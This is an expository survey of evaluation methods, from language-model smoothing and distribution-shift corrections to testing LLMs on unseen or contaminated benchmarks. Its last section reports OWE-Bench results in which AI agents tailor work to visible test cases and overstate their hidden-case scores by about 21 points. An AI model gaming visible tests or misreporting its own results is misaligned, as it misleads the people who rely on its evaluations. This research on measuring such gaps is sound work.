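Until the late 1990s, researchers compared only a few of these methods at a time. Katz tested his method against two others on 100 sentences and got trigram perplexities of 88, 89 and 91, which are too close to show much about which method was best. Chen and Goodman tested all the widely used methods on four collections: the Brown corpus of general American English, business news, telephone conversations, and television and radio news. They varied the amount of training text from about 100 sentences to more than a million, and tuned each method's settings on held-out text.

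Kneser–Ney and Chen and Goodman's variant of it had the lowest perplexity on every collection and at every training size, for both bigrams and trigrams. Chen and Goodman attributed this advantage to counting contexts. Their variant uses separate discounts for pairs seen once, twice, and three or more times, and it consistently beat the original. Jelinek–Mercer did better than Katz on small training sets and worse on large ones, so a test at a single size could have favoured either. Add-one did far worse than even a simple form of Jelinek–Mercer. In speech recognition, better smoothing reduced the share of wrong words by up to one percentage point.

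Katz's method and several others did much worse when trained on one set of 30,000 sentences from the telephone conversations than on slightly larger or smaller sets, because a long passage appeared twice in that set. Triples that would have occurred once occurred twice, so formulas that rely on the number of triples seen once gave the wrong discounts. Chen and Goodman's variant was unaffected because it had enough discounts to adjust and set them using held-out text, which did not contain the duplication.

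Methods with few settings could be tuned well on little held-out text. Chen and Goodman normally used 2,500 held-out sentences. With much smaller held-out sets, perplexity rose by up to about 2% for Jelinek–Mercer, which can have hundreds of weights, but hardly at all for their own variant, which has about ten settings.

### Chomsky's sentences under a model with 16 classes

The broader class does not have to be a shorter context. Pereira returned to Chomsky's example with a bigram model that links each word to the next through a small number of word classes:

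p(w | v) = Σ_c p(c | v) × p(w | c)

The preceding word v makes some classes c likely, and each class makes some words likely. A standard fitting procedure chose the classes to make the newspaper training text as probable as possible. With 16 classes and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the model needs about 640,000 probabilities instead of 400 million, so it has plenty of data for each. Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the newspapers, words that behave like "green" probably do come before words that behave like "ideas".

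Pereira's model made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. This refutes Chomsky's claim that any statistical model must treat the two sentences alike. It doesn't show that probability can replace grammar, since a grammatical sentence can still be less probable than an ungrammatical one made of more common words. Sprouse et al. later accepted that Chomsky's argument fails for these two sentences, and gave a ratio of about 38 based on word triples. But they treated whether likelihood could be the basis of a theory of grammar as a separate question. The gap between 38 and 200,000 shows how much the estimated probability of an unseen sentence depends on the model.

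### A second newswire

All these methods assume that an unseen case behaves like a broader class of cases that the data contain. For Jelinek–Mercer and Katz, the class is the same word in any context. For Kneser–Ney, it is the same word on its first appearance in each context, and for Pereira, it is words that occur in similar contexts. Add-one uses the broadest class, since it treats every unseen pair as equally likely.

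Held-out text can show which class works best, but only for text from the same source. Rosenfeld reports that when researchers trained a model on Dow Jones newswire and applied it to Associated Press newswire from the same period, its perplexity doubled, although the two newswires look very similar to a human reader. This means the typical probability the model gave to the next word fell by half. For comparison, Rosenfeld considers a 10–20% reduction in perplexity from a better model noteworthy.

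A small amount of text from the right source helped a model more than a large amount from the wrong one. For modelling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcripts from such conversations worked much better than 140 million words of television and radio news. Adding the 140 million words of news to a model already trained on 2.5 million words of conversation improved its performance in use by only a few percentage points. Rosenfeld cites an estimate that another million words of conversation would have helped more than 30 million words from elsewhere.

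The very close match in Church and Gale's table comes partly from how they split the text. They first divided the newswire into two half-year periods, but the halves were quite different, so they took alternate pairs to make them as alike as possible. This was reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the table shows Good–Turing's accuracy when the language hasn't changed between training and testing. Manning and Schütze describe a related disagreement about how to choose test text. Some researchers took random sentences from the whole collection, to match the training text as closely as possible. Others set aside long continuous stretches because the language will have changed a little by the time a system is used, and they accepted slightly worse scores for a more realistic test.

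### Pooling test results

An evaluator with a sparse test can borrow from this work. Suppose a test has 1,000 items spread over 50 topics and 10 languages. There are 500 combinations with two items each on average, and some have none. If a model gets both of its tax questions in Portuguese right, an accuracy of 100% for that combination is about as unreliable as the probability of a word triple seen twice. Jelinek and Mercer's formula carries over directly:

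estimated accuracy = λ × accuracy on tax questions in Portuguese + (1 − λ) × accuracy on tax questions in all languages

For a combination with no examples, λ is zero and the estimate backs off to the one for the topic. The evaluator has to choose how broad the class should be. Manning and Schütze describe this trade-off for word contexts, where narrow classes allow finer distinctions but contain too few examples for reliable estimates. Some recent work pools test items by how demanding they are instead of by topic.

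The evaluator can use held-out data here too, by hiding some graded items, predicting their results from the rest, and keeping the pooling method that predicts best. To test how well the method works for empty combinations, the evaluator should hide whole combinations and not just single items, for the same reason that Kneser and Ney counted only first appearances. With so few items, tuning one or two weights is also safer than tuning hundreds.

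The analogy breaks down because smoothing improves a model by filling in its predictions, whereas evaluation estimates how often the model is wrong without changing it. Even a rough smoothed probability for an unseen word pair can be much better than zero. But a rough estimate of accuracy may be worse than no estimate, because if the model fails on tax questions in Portuguese, pooling those questions with ones in other languages hides the failure.

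Language modellers also had two advantages that evaluators lack. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen words fixes how much to divide among them, whereas accuracies on different kinds of input have no fixed sum. Checking also took the modellers little work, because the next word in ordinary text is itself the right answer, so 50,000 words of held-out text provide 50,000 checks. An evaluator usually has to write or collect each item and establish the correct answer.

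Even with smoothing, modellers had to test their models. The Dow Jones model could give a probability to every word of the Associated Press text, but researchers had to measure its perplexity on that text to learn that it had doubled.

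## Carrying test results to a different population, from 2000

Evaluators usually don't have correct answers for inputs from a new setting, so they can't measure how much worse a model performs there, as language modellers could when they moved a model to a second newswire. Since about 2000, statisticians and machine learning researchers have worked out how much information these unlabelled inputs can add to a labelled test set.

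Researchers began with two simple kinds of *distribution shift*, a difference in the inputs or their correct answers between testing and use. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the frequency of the classes changes, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Either assumption leads to a formula for accuracy in the new setting.

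### Weighting each test item

Let a(x) be the model's accuracy on input x, and let p_test(x) and p_new(x) be the probabilities of that input in the test and in the new setting. Expected accuracy in the new setting is the sum of p_new(x) × a(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_test(x) gives

A_new = Σ p_test(x) × w(x) × a(x), where w(x) = p_new(x)/p_test(x)

The ratio w(x), called the *importance weight*, is how many times as common the input is in the new population as in the test set. The sum is now an average over the test distribution, so the evaluator can estimate it from test items. The evaluator scores each result as 1 or 0, multiplies it by the item's weight, and averages over all n items.

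In the running example, the model got 784 of 800 easy items and 116 of 200 hard items right. Easy inputs make up 80% of the test but 40% of use, so each easy item has a weight of 0.5. Hard inputs make up 20% of the test but 60% of use, so each hard item has a weight of 3. The estimate is (0.5 × 784 + 3 × 116)/1,000 = 74%, the same as before. The weighted form also works when each input has its own weight.

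In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied using these weights to fit models. With plenty of data, the ratio is the best weight unless a model of the chosen form can match the truth exactly, in which case equal weights are best. Cross-validation evaluates a model by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proved that weighting the test results makes the error estimate almost unbiased under covariate shift, for any model and any measure of error. A small bias remains because each round trains on slightly less data than the final model gets.

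One demonstration used 150 points centred on 1 to fit straight lines to a curve, then applied the lines to inputs centred on 2. The average error on the new inputs was 0.356 when the settings for the fit were chosen by ordinary cross-validation, and 0.077 when they were chosen by weighted cross-validation. The best possible choice would have given 0.069.

The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the weights. These are unknown for user prompts, because nobody can look up how often a particular prompt occurs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* notes that estimating the two distributions separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, since each is hard to estimate. Evaluators can instead train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c). An input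 with c = 0.75 is three times as common in the new setting as in the test set. The weights are only as good as the classifier. If it doesn't pick up the difference between easy and hard items, every item gets a weight of 1 and the estimate stays at 90%.

### What happens as overlap vanishes

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few items do most of the work. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

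n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²

In the example, this is 1,000²/(800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500, so the 1,000 test items give about as much precision as 500 items drawn from the new setting. That implies a margin of ±3.8 points. The exact margin is ±4.1 because results on the heavily weighted hard items also vary more, which the formula ignores.

The loss grows quickly when the test contains fewer hard items. In every row of the table, the test has 1,000 items and 60% of the inputs in the new setting are hard.

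| Hard items in the test | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 500 |
| 50 | 12 | 136 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 |
| 1 | 600 | 3 |

In the last row, the estimate is about 99% if the model gets the one hard item right and about 39% if it doesn't.

If the test has no hard items, the effective sample size is misleading. Evaluators often rescale weights so that they average 1. Every easy item then has a weight of 1, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, and the estimate is 98%. The effective sample size depends only on the weights of items in the test, so it can't show that a whole kind is missing. The average weight before rescaling is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.4 because only 40% of the new inputs are easy.

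Sugiyama and colleagues call their setting "weak" extrapolation because the new region contains some training examples, though few. For training, they discuss reducing the influence of large weights by raising all weights to a power between 0 and 1. If an evaluator used a power of one half, the effective sample size in the example would rise from 500 to about 830, but the estimate would be 83%, nine points too high.

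### When the frequency of the classes changes

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a model in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 0.1% of the patients in the training data have the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. The clinic has no confirmed diagnoses for the January patients yet, but it wants to know how many of them have pneumonia and whether the model is still accurate.

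Label shift makes both questions answerable. Take a simpler detector that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives. On a balanced test set, half positive and half negative, its accuracy is (80 + 90)/2 = 85%. If positives look the same in the new population as in the old, and negatives do too, those two rates carry over. When a share π of the new population is positive, the detector flags a share

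f = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

The evaluator can observe f without labels. If it is 24%, then π = (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 20%, and accuracy is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88%. This is higher than in the balanced test because the detector is more accurate on negatives, which make up a larger share of the new population. However, an individual flag is less reliable because only 67% of flagged cases are positive, compared with 89% in the balanced test.

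With more classes, each class the model can predict has one such equation. The rates in these equations form the *confusion matrix*, which the evaluator inverts to solve for the class frequencies. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a version of this estimator in 1966.

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described the confusion matrix as the standard method and proposed an alternative for classifiers that output a probability for each class. It starts from the old class frequencies and repeats two steps:

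1. For each new input, multiply the probability of each class by its estimated new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
2. Average these probabilities over all the new inputs to get a better estimate of the class frequencies.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the iterative method estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred toward an even split. A likely reason for the confusion matrix's error is that the team computed the matrix on the training set, where a classifier makes fewer mistakes than on new data. The iterative method can go wrong because it treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*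 (2020) notes that it can do worse than the confusion matrix when researchers apply it naively.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the confusion-matrix estimate converges on the truth if label shift holds, every class in the new population also occurs in the labelled data, and the matrix has an inverse. The model may be biased or inaccurate. However, inverting the matrix can magnify small errors in it, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise. The detector above divides by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so an error of 2 points in f becomes about 3 points in π. If it flagged 50% of positives and 40% of negatives, it would divide by 0.1 and the error would be 20 points. If it flagged both equally often, f would not depend on π.

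If the first detector flags only 5% of a new population, the formula estimates that −7% of the population is positive, which is impossible. Unless f comes from a small sample, this result means that label shift can't be the whole explanation.

The confusion matrix also requires a fixed list of classes, which rules out outcomes such as blood pressure or price. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) remove that restriction in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They start with a guess about how the distribution of outcomes has changed and use the new inputs to improve it in stages. An earlier method of theirs converged on the right answer even from a bad guess, but could then be very imprecise. The new method achieves the smallest variance possible for a broad class of estimators, though it still needs label shift to hold.

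### One set of data, two answers

Covariate shift gives different estimates for the same detector. If the flag is all the evaluator knows about each case, the assumption is that the chance of being positive given the flag has not changed. In the balanced test, 89% of flagged cases and 18% of unflagged cases were positive. With 24% of the new population flagged, 0.24 × 89% + 0.76 × 18% = 35% are positive, instead of 20%. Accuracy is 0.24 × 89% + 0.76 × 82% = 84%, instead of 88%. The data fit both assumptions, even though covariate shift implies that the detector has become less accurate since the test and the earlier assumption implies that it has become more accurate.

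*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. In its example, the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve, and only the proportions of the two curves change. Any method that estimates error correctly under covariate shift is then wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues suggest asking what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption for diagnosis. During an epidemic, pneumonia still produces the same cough, but a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Covariate shift is more natural when a model predicts effects from causes.

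In deployed systems, the population and the software that records it can change together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because the software fails to match users to their listening records and enters zeros, which does not change the users themselves.

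They simulated each case alone and both together, and compared two estimators, importance weighting and optimal transport, with assuming that performance had not changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a labelled old one and copies the old record's outcome, which suits a recording fault. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

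| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well only for the change it was designed for. Importance weighting treated users with a false zero as if they had really stopped listening. When both changes occurred, both estimators did worse than making no correction. Leest and colleagues propose using the software's records to identify which faults occurred. The evaluator then reproduces those faults in the labelled data and corrects separately for the change in population. This generally improved the estimates in tests on real datasets with simulated faults, but it depends on the software recording enough to identify the fault.

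### A bound that assumes neither kind of shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took another route. For yes/no tasks, they derived an upper limit on the error in the new setting without assuming covariate shift or label shift. For any model h in a chosen class of models,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ

The old error is the model's error rate on the original distribution, which a held-out test set estimates.

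The divergence d measures how different the old and new inputs are by comparing how often models in the class disagree on them. Any two models disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The largest gap between those shares, over all pairs of models in the class, is ½d. If the inputs have not changed, d is zero, and computing it requires no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that any single model in the class can achieve.

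The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The two models disagree at most ½d more often on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. The error rate of h on new inputs is therefore at most its error rate on old inputs, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of h*'s error rates on old and new inputs.

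The bound can be very loose. Suppose the items in the running example are yes/no questions, and the class contains two models that disagree on every hard item and on no easy one. They disagree on 20% of the old items and 60% of the new ones, so ½d is at least 40 points. The model's old error is 10%, so the bound on its new error is at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Importance weighting gave an estimate of 26%, but that estimate requires assuming that accuracy on each kind of item stays the same.

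To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence. Estimating d from m inputs in each setting adds a margin of

4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m)

for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. Here V is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of answers. For a simple class with V = 10, the margin at 95% confidence is 57 points with 10,000 inputs from each setting and 7 points with a million. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

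More unlabelled inputs don't help estimate λ, because it includes the error rate of h* in the new setting, which nobody can calculate without correct answers from there. Evaluators have to argue that λ is small. A spam filter trained on many people's mail should work for a new user if people generally agree on what spam is, because one rule would then work for everyone. If the new user wants the newsletters that others mark as spam, λ is large, but the user's unlabelled mail doesn't show whether they want them.

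Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the bound but leaves λ in place. A model meets the new benchmark if it disagrees with each model f in the class, on the new inputs, no more often than f was wrong on the old ones. Such a model's new error is at most about λ, because it can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where it disagrees with h*, which happens no more often than h* was wrong on the old inputs. The bound for the older approach, training a model to do well on the old data, adds that model's old error to λ, which already includes an old error rate. Checking the benchmark requires only labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. In related work that Stavropoulos builds on, a learning method can return no model when it can't certify that the old data carry over.

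### Two worlds that look the same

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple example to show why no method can do without λ or some substitute for it. In the example, every possible input has a number. The test contains only odd-numbered inputs, and the correct answer to each is "no". The new setting contains only even-numbered inputs, and the correct answer to all of them is "no" in world A and "yes" in world B.

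The labelled test data are identical in the two worlds, and so are the unlabelled new inputs. A model that always answers "no" scores 100% on the test. On the new inputs, it scores 100% in world A and 0% in world B. Any method of estimating its accuracy from these data must return the same estimate in both worlds, so the estimate is wrong by at least 50 points in one of them.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no input has different correct answers in the two settings. The divergence is also tiny in both if the models are simple cut-offs that answer "yes" on one side of a point and "no" on the other, since odd and even numbers alternate along the whole line. Only λ differs. It is zero in world A and close to 1 in world B. Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee successful learning, even under covariate shift.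 The two together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

This result is consistent with the proof that importance weighting works under covariate shift, because that proof also requires every new input to have some chance of appearing in the test, and the construction gives even-numbered inputs none. Giving each of them a tiny probability in the test would meet the condition, but a sample of realistic size would still contain none of them. Real inputs such as prompts present much the same problem, because the same one rarely appears in two samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The running example avoided the problem only by sorting inputs into two kinds and assuming equal accuracy within each.

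Garg and colleagues prove a general version of the result for accuracy. Suppose an evaluator knows the exact distribution of the old inputs and their labels, and of the new inputs without labels. The evaluator still cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for the correct answers. If two possibilities remain, some model agrees with one more than the other, so its accuracy depends on which is true. In general, then, determining a model's accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible model. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator based on a model's confidence.

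### Guarantees for a single input

Even without a shift in population, test results can't show whether a model is right about a particular untested input, unless the evaluator assumes that the input resembles those in the test. Suppose a model scores 90% on a large random test and a user sends a prompt that was not in it. If the correct answer to that prompt alone were different, the model's response could change from right to wrong, while the test data would stay the same and average accuracy would hardly change.

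Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved a limit on methods that predict a range for a numerical answer. Such methods can easily produce ranges that contain the right answer 90% of the time on average, whatever the distribution. But a method that guarantees 90% for each individual input, whatever the distribution, must produce ranges of infinite average length wherever single inputs have zero probability.

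In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Barber, Candès and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which applies to every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population. One crude way to meet it is to make the ranges much wider for everyone. If ranges contain the right answer 99.5% of the time overall, no group with 5% of the inputs can have a miss rate above 10%, because its misses alone would exceed 0.5% of all inputs. Barber and colleagues showed that without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better than this. The difficulty comes from having to cover every conceivable group. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, such as ten languages, an evaluator can test each one separately, but must collect enough labelled items in all ten.

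## Testing language models on questions absent from their training data, from 2018

The direct way to measure a model's accuracy in a new setting is to collect labelled items from that setting, but the result is misleading if those items were in the training data. This is hard to rule out for a language model trained on much of the web. Outsiders usually can't search the data, and even the developer has to decide how different a question must be before it counts as new. A question may be new only in its wording or numbers, combine familiar parts in a new way, or need a method that appears nowhere in the data. A model can do well on one of these kinds of question and badly on another.

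### A known verb in new commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, introduced SCAN, a test in which a neural network translates simple commands into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. A grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard tool for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

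| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

Every test command in the random split was new as a whole, but its parts had appeared in many training commands. Training on 4% of the commands was enough for the networks to reach about 93% accuracy on this split.

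The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because turning left is part of the correct answer to many other training commands, such as "walk left", so they could learn how the action fits into a longer sequence. The action JUMP appeared in the answer to only one training command. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks were generalizing from many similar examples, whereas a person who knows "walk twice" needs to learn only what "jump" means to understand "jump twice".

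One network got over 99.5% of its training commands right but only 0.08% of the new "jump" commands. The same rules determine the correct answer to every command, so the covariate shift assumption held exactly. But importance weighting could not have predicted the drop, because the longer "jump" commands had zero probability under the training distribution.

A network's success on one command did not reliably predict its success on similar commands. In the "turn left" experiment, a network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". An evaluator would probably have assumed that a model able to translate the longer command could also translate the shorter one.

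### Later models on SCAN

Lake and Baroni chose their splits by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced a scale for how new the combinations in a test are. If a combination of parts makes up a share p of those in the training set and a share q of those in the test set, then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

The sum runs over all combinations. The divergence is 0 if both sets contain the combinations in the same proportions and 1 if they share no combinations. Because the exponent on p is small, whether a combination occurred in training matters much more than how often it occurred. Accuracy on SCAN fell steeply as the divergence rose. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0% on the split with longer action sequences.

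Three years later, a general language model reached 99.7% accuracy on that split without any training on SCAN's commands beyond a few examples in its prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 break each command into shorter ones, translate those in order, and build each answer from the earlier ones. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the same model reached 16.2%.

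The prompt included 14 worked translations that Zhou and colleagues chose to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. Breaking up a long command therefore turned an unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. SCAN had also been public for years, so GPT-3 may have seen parts of it in training. But memory alone can't explain the result, because the same model did badly without breaking up the commands.

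Networks trained only on SCAN have not improved in the same way. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a score of 99.6% for a specialised model that learned from random artificial grammars and received SCAN's grammar as part of its input. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN's commands still failed on longer sequences and new templates. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), most near-perfect methods need either extra training data or special architectures that have not proved useful beyond such tests. Researchers still use SCAN to compare training methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), but a high score can now come from several quite different abilities.

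### How often the training data mention a number

With web-scale data, few words or numbers are completely absent, but some are far rarer than others. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, examined how this affects arithmetic. They used GPT-J-6B and two smaller models because their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. For each number, they counted its occurrences in the Pile and measured the model's accuracy on problems containing it. They then calculated

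performance gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Its accuracy for the rarest tenth was therefore at most 22.4%. On addition problems, it scored 88.2% overall and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, its training data.

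Frequency does not explain the whole gap. Small and round numbers are common in text but also easy to multiply, and Razeghi and colleagues did not retrain the models on altered text to separate the effects of frequency and ease. But accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are almost the same size. With eight examples in the prompt, the gap nearly vanished for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

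*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found a similar effect for whole tasks. It compared common and rare variants of seven tasks, including different versions of Pig Latin, and models did substantially better on the common variant of all seven. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It found that o1 was much less sensitive to how common a task is. Some of this sensitivity remained when the tasks were harder, so an easy test could have missed it.

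Newer work suggests that how often a fact appears in the training data still strongly affects whether a model can recall it. *NanoKnow* (2026) studied nanochat, a small model with public training data, on questions whose answers appear in those data. Accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that memorized text mattered most for factual questions. A model usually can't work out a fact it hasn't seen, such as a stranger's birthday, the way it can work out an unfamiliar sum.

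A model can also answer correctly by relying on how often its training data mentions something, without knowing the relevant facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in one open model's training data and found that larger countries tended to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore correctly answer many questions about which of two countries is larger by picking the one mentioned more often. This shortcut would probably give the wrong answer for France and Kazakhstan, and an evaluator couldn't detect such cases from a high score on random pairs.

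An evaluator with access to the training data can report accuracy separately for rare and common terms, then weight the results by how often each occurs in use. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot do this.

### Fresh and altered questions

Another approach is to write new questions that resemble an old test as closely as possible. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems published in 2021, was so popular by 2024 that many researchers suspected models had memorized it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of matching difficulty written by people. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the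 text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. Researchers had tried the same approach in 2019 with ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, although the solution method stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they added remarks that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer, which lowered scores by up to 65%. For example, a problem asking how many kiwis someone picked over three days mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five.

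A drop in accuracy when a problem's numbers are changed suggests that the model partly relied on having seen the original. Adding an irrelevant remark makes the problem harder, since the model must work out what to ignore, so a drop in that case does not show memorization. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and their scores do not describe current models.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested for memorization by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so that they described key subjects indirectly. They report that scores fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models. This is weak evidence of memorization. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a scoring fault is likely. The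 paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the same comparison, which doesn't match the 7.0 reported.

### Detecting contamination

Evaluators would need fewer new tests if they could tell which old ones were contaminated. When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it published evidence of contamination from an automated search. GPT-5 received each task's description and correct fix, then had 15 turns to prompt another model to reproduce details of the task. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that the models had been trained on part of the test, but not how much this raised their scores.

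The test also contained errors that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its earlier model o3 did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the test). If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the test could score at most about 84%, only slightly above the best published score of 80.9%.

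OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had reached 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. A benchmark made of new questions can therefore avoid most contamination and still not measure what it was meant to.

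Statistical methods for detecting contamination are not yet reliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them, mostly in cases where they knew what the model had trained on:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model finds the suspect texts more predictable than similar texts it has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but uses a second model to write the comparison texts.
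- CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, so a drop in confidence suggests that it has already seen the data.

Only 201 of 335 verdicts on whether a model had trained on particular data were correct (60%). One experiment used samples about the size of an ordinary test, half of them from data the models had trained on and half from data they had not. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12 and CoDeC in 16. CoDeC classified the data as trained on in every case, because it could not distinguish the training data from unseen data of the same kind.

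The most accurate method in that experiment requires comparison texts from the same distribution as the suspect test that were certainly not in the model's training data. Such texts rarely exist for a public test. If the two sets of texts differ in other ways, those differences can produce a false positive for contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data are still the best evidence.

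### Cases hidden from an agent

Keeping test cases private prevents most contamination, but an AI agent can still tailor its work to the examples it receives. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster, each with a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. The agent receives some cases to work with, and the evaluators then use the same formula to score its finished work on those cases and on hidden ones. Across the 21 tasks that allowed this comparison, the average score of 14 models was 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The models' own estimates of their hidden scores were 21 points too high on average.

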